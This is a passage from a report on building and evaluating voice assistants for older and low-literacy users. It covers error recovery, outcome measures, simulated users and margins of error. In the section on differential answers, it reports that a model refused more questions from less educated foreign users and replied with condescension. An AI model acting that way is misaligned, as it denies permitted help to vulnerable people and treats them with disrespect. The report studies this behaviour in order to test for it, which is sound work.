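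After a misunderstanding, an assistant should keep what the user said and reconsider what it assumed. This approach is consistent with both simulation findings, which seem to conflict about how much to keep. Morosini and colleagues found that starting again wasted effort, while Laban and colleagues found that models stick to their earlier answers. In the photo example, the assistant should keep the request, "Send Anna the photo from Sunday", and reconsider its assumption that Anna is the neighbour.

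If the same request has failed twice, the assistant should change its approach, because hearing the request a third time probably won't help. It can ask about one missing detail, offer two likely meanings or switch from speech to buttons. It can also explain the problem. In the home study, an experienced user asked Alexa to control an ordinary light. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that Alexa should have explained that the light needed a smart connection, which would have saved her from rewording a request that could never work.

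They also cite research in which too much correction made people think less of an assistant. If a user says "no" to someone else in the room and the assistant apologises and starts asking questions, it has created a new breakdown.

Neither home study tested an undo command, but the people who could not correct their medication records clearly needed one. Saying "No, I haven't taken it yet" should change the record at once and bring the reminder back. Users should be able to undo an action by voice or with one obvious button.

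The assistant must also be honest about what it can't undo. Deleting a message may not remove it from the other person's phone, and a bank may be unable to recall a payment. The assistant should say so immediately, while the user still has time to ring the person or the bank.

The assistant should offer the user a human helper, who can see the phone, ask about things the assistant missed or do the task another way. The assistant can also give the helper a clear summary, since Sharifi and colleagues found that helpers understood older people's requests better after a model had rephrased them. They did not test a handover in the middle of a failed conversation.

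There is no evidence on when the assistant should offer to contact a helper. Two failed attempts to clear up the misunderstanding seems a reasonable limit, or fewer if the matter is urgent. The user should choose the helper and hear the summary of the problem before the assistant sends it: "I'll tell your daughter that your videos won't turn sideways. Is that all right?" Some people would rather ask a neighbour, ring the phone company or try again tomorrow.

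## Testing whether the assistant works for these users

A developer needs more than one measure to tell whether an assistant works for the woman with the doctor's appointment, because an assistant can improve almost any single score by getting worse at something else. For example, an assistant that never asks questions will avoid needless ones, but it will also fail to ask the necessary ones.

### What to measure

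| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success as the user judges it | Requests where the user says they got what they wanted | People may say "yes" out of politeness or miss a fluent wrong answer |
| Wrong actions | Messages, payments and reminders that don't match the intent | A total gives a misdirected photo the same weight as a misdirected payment |
| Needless questions | Questions whose answers could not have changed what the assistant did | An assistant that always guesses gets a perfect score |
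| Questions not asked | Guesses the assistant made when an important detail was missing | Lucky guesses hide the problem |
| Personal data opened without need | Messages, photos and entries beyond what the request warranted | A check of the reply alone misses data the assistant read but didn't mention |
| Suggestions overridden | Suggestions the user rejects | A low rate may mean good suggestions, or that refusing was too hard |
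| Turns to recovery | Turns between a breakdown and a successful result | The average leaves out people who never recovered |
| People who give up | Requests the user abandons | Silence may mean that the user already has what they need |

Developers need to read recovery time together with the number of people who give up. Suppose ten people run into a misunderstanding with each of two assistants. With the first, five people recover in two turns and five give up. With the second, five recover in two turns and five in six. The average recovery takes two turns with the first assistant and four with the second, so the first looks twice as fast even though half its users gave up.

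Existing tests cover only some of these measures. ClarifyMT-Bench counts both needless and missing questions, but AgentCIBench scores only what agents send, not what they read. Scores for one component can also overstate how well the whole system works. In FormBharo, the typical language model filled in 99% of fields correctly from perfect transcripts, but at most about 92% from real ones.

Automatic checks of success often disagree with users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played airline or online shop customers dealing with an AI agent. A program then checked whether the final database matched the expected one. People considered 70.6% of the failing conversations successful, and 33% of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

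The program accepts only one final result, so it can fail an agent that found another good solution. But the customers could also have missed a wrong entry in the database. A developer should record both the program's result and the customer's judgement, and have someone examine the cases where they differ. A language model is a poor substitute for the user here. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations as much more human-like than the participants did, and gave higher ratings for whether they would use the agent again.

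### When a count stops meaning success

Zubatiy and colleagues describe how their own measures failed over eight years of research. In their Google Home studies, they logged 9,328 interactions and treated more use as a sign of success. Each error counted as an interaction, so a person who tried the same command five times scored higher than one who succeeded on the first try.

Low interaction counts are also ambiguous for Robin, their language-model companion. A resident may have no interactions because they heard the morning check-in and needed nothing more, or because they were in the shower and missed it. Long conversations are no easier to interpret, since they may be pleasant chats or misunderstandings.

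The team now talks to participants every week instead of only at the end, and counts the turns in each conversation. They mainly recommend giving users' own accounts more weight than the numbers. When participants described success, they talked about relief, companionship, trust and independence, never about counts or completed tasks.

That is good advice for finding out whether Robin is worth having. It works less well for finding errors, because people can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, and someone with memory problems may not recall Tuesday's reminder by Friday, so developers still need a record of what the assistant did. The Robin study is at an early stage and can't yet show whether the new measures work better.

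### What an average hides

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete online-shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. It succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with users in the United States. The table separates results for speakers of Standard American English from those for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

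| Age | Standard American English, % | African American Vernacular English, % |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 |
| 55+ | 52.1 | 33.4 |

The researchers recruited about 40 people for each group except the one with the lowest score, which had only 22. If the other group aged 55 and over had exactly 40 people, the average for that age range would be about 45%, almost the same as for all US users. A developer who checked the results only by age would conclude that older people did as well as everyone else.

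The gap between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The 33.4% figure is imprecise because it comes from so few people, but it is a good reason to recruit more of them.

The developer of an assistant for older and low-literacy users should at least report results by reading ability, hearing, dialect and experience with devices. It should measure these directly, since age and schooling are poor substitutes. It should also set a minimum score for each group, so that good results for fluent readers can't make up for failures among people who read little.

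### Four ways of testing

| Method | What it does well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted trials | Repeats the same requests after every software change | Wordings that nobody thought to include |
| Simulated users | Produces thousands of conversations quickly | Real confusion, impatience and giving up |
| Laboratory sessions | Lets researchers see where people hesitate and ask what they meant | Distractions at home, and requests people make for their own reasons |
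| Home deployments | Shows whether people keep using the assistant and recover without help | Rare mistakes, because these studies are slow and usually small |

The methods work best in roughly this order. Scripts and simulations can catch obvious faults before users encounter them. In a laboratory, the researcher can find out what the participant intends, which logs seldom show. But if the researcher says, "Set a reminder for Friday at two," participants will probably repeat those words. Showing them a picture of an appointment card would reveal more about how they phrase requests, and someone can explain the card to people who can't read it.

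Home studies reveal problems that the other methods would probably miss, such as people thanking a ringing reminder to make it stop. They also record private life, so participants need an easy way to pause the recording and delete parts of it.

### Ninety trials with a care robot

In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, Liu, Vu and Liu (2026) tested a robot that can escort people, fetch things and call a nurse. They gave it nine spoken instructions, ten times each, in a simulated care facility. They compared a version that used a language model with one that looked for keywords.

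| Type of instruction | Example | Language model | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Take me to the restroom." | 29/30 | 30/30 |
| Indirect | "I'm thirsty." | 28/30 | 0/30 |
| Over two turns | Asking for the restroom, then for the nurse station instead | 27/30 | 14/30 |
| All | | 84/90 | 44/90 |

The test shows that the language model can fairly consistently handle indirect requests that the keyword system can't. Repeating an instruction is useful because language models don't always respond to it the same way, but ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

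The overall scores of 93% and 49% are a poor guide to performance in a real care home, because they depend on the mix of instructions. Suppose 80% of residents' requests were explicit, 10% indirect and 10% spread over two turns. With the same success rates for each type, the language model would get about 96% right and the keyword system 85%, which would shrink the gap from 44 points to 11.

Ninety trials also cover only nine ways of asking for something. Another resident might say "My mouth's like sandpaper", and repeating "I'm thirsty" a hundred times wouldn't show whether the robot understands that.

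The researchers also decided what each instruction meant. They counted calling a nurse as the correct response to "My leg hurts", but a resident who says this might want a chair, or just sympathy. A test of intent has to let the speaker say whether the robot got it right. Ten people rated the robot in a separate user study, but all of them were aged 20 to 30.

### Can a program stand in for an older user?

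Researchers were trying to simulate older users well before language models. Georgila, Wolters and Moore (2008), in *Simulating the Behaviour of Older versus Younger Users*, used the 447 appointment-booking dialogues described earlier. Their program predicted a caller's next action, such as accepting an option or volunteering a day, from the previous two actions in the dialogue.

The older callers used 389 distinct actions. The younger callers used 125, all of which the older callers also used. The table shows the percentage of real callers' actions that the program reproduced.

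| Trained on | Tested on older callers, % | Tested on younger callers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Older callers | 40 | 61 |
| Younger callers | 25 | 54 |

A program trained on younger callers was a poor model of older ones. The program trained on older callers modeled younger ones fairly well, though it made more wrong predictions about them than the program trained on younger callers did. Georgila and colleagues concluded that researchers should collect less data from students and more from middle-aged and older people. But even the best program missed 60% of what older callers did.

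A developer can tell a language model to play a 78-year-old who reads with difficulty, but there is little evidence that the model behaves like such a person, though it will sound plausible. The closest test of reading ability is in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026). Balog and Bakken had 2,359 Norwegian pupils answer questions about short texts, then told language models to answer like a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who sometimes makes mistakes. The pupils got 68.7% right, GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

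Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by limiting how many facts the model could keep from each text and making it answer from those alone. Adults with low literacy are not children, and many understand speech well. Still, if a model playing a ten-year-old understands nearly everything it reads, it will probably understand written questions that would confuse an adult who reads little.

There is less evidence on simulating older people with language models. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) reports that simulated elderly shoppers behaved much like middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned health concerns or unfamiliar technology. This was an informal observation, with no real shoppers for comparison. Making the simulated shoppers complain more about health and gadgets wouldn't necessarily help, since it could just replace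 a middle-aged character with a stereotype.

Simulated users are also too easy to deal with. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. When the researchers told a simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled them less overall. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), a comparison with real purchases, reports that simulated customers don't give up, which matters for any test that counts the people who do.

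Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success on some tasks and overestimate it on others. Seshadri and colleagues found that on tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with the Americans. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's overall score from 67% to 76%.

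Simulators are therefore useful for finding faults and comparing many versions of an assistant, but they can't show that an assistant works for older or low-literacy people. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the version that did best in simulation is still the best. For this assistant, those people should include older adults and people with low literacy.

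### How many people to test

Suppose 15 people each make 20 requests, and a quarter of the 300 requests go wrong. This is close to the error rate in the month-long Alexa study. If the requests were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. But requests from the same person aren't independent. Someone with a quiet voice may have trouble with most of their requests, so their twentieth request adds less information than a first request from somebody new.

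The *within-person correlation* measures this. It is 0 if a person's requests are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if everything either works or fails for a given person. With *m* requests per person and a correlation of *ρ*, the sample is worth fewer independent requests by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 300 requests are then worth about 103 independent ones, and the margin is

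1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 103) = 0.084

or about 8 points. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%. The table shows what happens with other numbers of people and requests.

| People | Requests each | Worth this many independent requests | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 103 | 8 |
| 15 | 40 | 122 | 8 |
| 30 | 20 | 207 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 34 | 14 |

Doubling the number of people narrows the margin much more than doubling the requests from each person, which barely changes it. The last row could be a subgroup, such as the five people in the study who read little. These margins are slightly too narrow because the formula works best with many people. The usual small-sample correction widens the first to about 9 points and the last to about 20. The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption, so a developer should estimate it from a pilot study.

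Detecting rare but serious mistakes takes far more trials. If an assistant makes 300 independent payments without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Scripted trials, with as many different wordings as possible, are the practical way to run that many.

### Does the assistant give some people worse answers?

An assistant may understand two people equally well and still give one of them a worse answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested for this by putting a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions. One experiment varied the user's education and country but kept hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the percentage of science questions that three models, now several generations old, answered correctly.

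| Model | No description | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse when given any description of the user, but it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. Its results therefore don't show a simple bias against people with little schooling.

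In other experiments, Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It told one fictional Russian villager that a question about ovulation had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in many of its replies to less educated users.

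The descriptions were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, but an assistant with memory may already have a note that its user left school at 12. A developer can run the same test by adding such a note to the stored profile and checking that the answers are as accurate as they are without it.

Newer tests mostly change how a request is worded instead of describing the user. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one model rewrote medical exam questions in different styles and another, GPT-5.4-mini, answered them. GPT-5.4-mini got 82.4% right in the "low literacy" style and 83.4% when the original question came with expert instructions to reason carefully. This was the only statistically significant difference among ten comparisons, so it could easily be chance. Automatically rewriting the questions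 before the model answered them cut the gap to half a point.

Writing tasks show a clearer effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 models on 5,000 English requests translated from Chinese with different levels of fluency. They scored each request from 1 to 4 on aspects such as spelling and vocabulary. For each extra point on one aspect, answers were 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, answers were about 0.21 points better when the model was ten times larger. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but requests with weak organisation or limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weakness. Someone who asks for help with a letter because they find writing hard may therefore get a worse letter.

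The gaps look larger when the assistant has to obtain the facts through conversation. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models play doctors and question simulated patients who had the same medical case but different levels of education. Diagnostic accuracy differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest education levels. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 simulated conversations with a program that helps choose an antidepressant. The program had to match what patients said to medical terms, which is harder with a phrase such as "my morning pill for my nerves" than with the name of the drug. Its first choice of term was right 81.9% of the time for patients with good health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited health literacy.

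One likely reason for the difference is that the exam questions in the study by Jin and colleagues already contained every relevant fact and a list of possible answers. In a conversation, a patient may leave a fact out or describe it vaguely, and the assistant has to notice. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Language models also wrote all the low-literacy wording, and real people may be easier or harder to understand. A good result on reworded exam questions therefore doesn't show that an assistant can hold a conversation with someone who reads little.

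### An acceptance checklist

The developer should choose the pass marks before the test starts, and repeat the scripted part whenever the underlying model changes.

- Older adults and people who read little took part, and the researchers measured reading ability instead of guessing it from age or schooling.
- Users judged whether each request succeeded, and someone examined every case where the log disagreed.
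- Every group reached the pass mark, with a margin of error that allows for repeated requests from the same person.
- Wrong payments, messages and deletions have their own, stricter limit.
- The results give needless questions and missing questions side by side.
- The assistant opened only the personal data that each request warranted.
- Users could refuse a suggestion and undo an action without help.
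- The recovery figures include everyone who gave up.
- Answers stayed as accurate and respectful when the user's profile mentioned little schooling or limited English.
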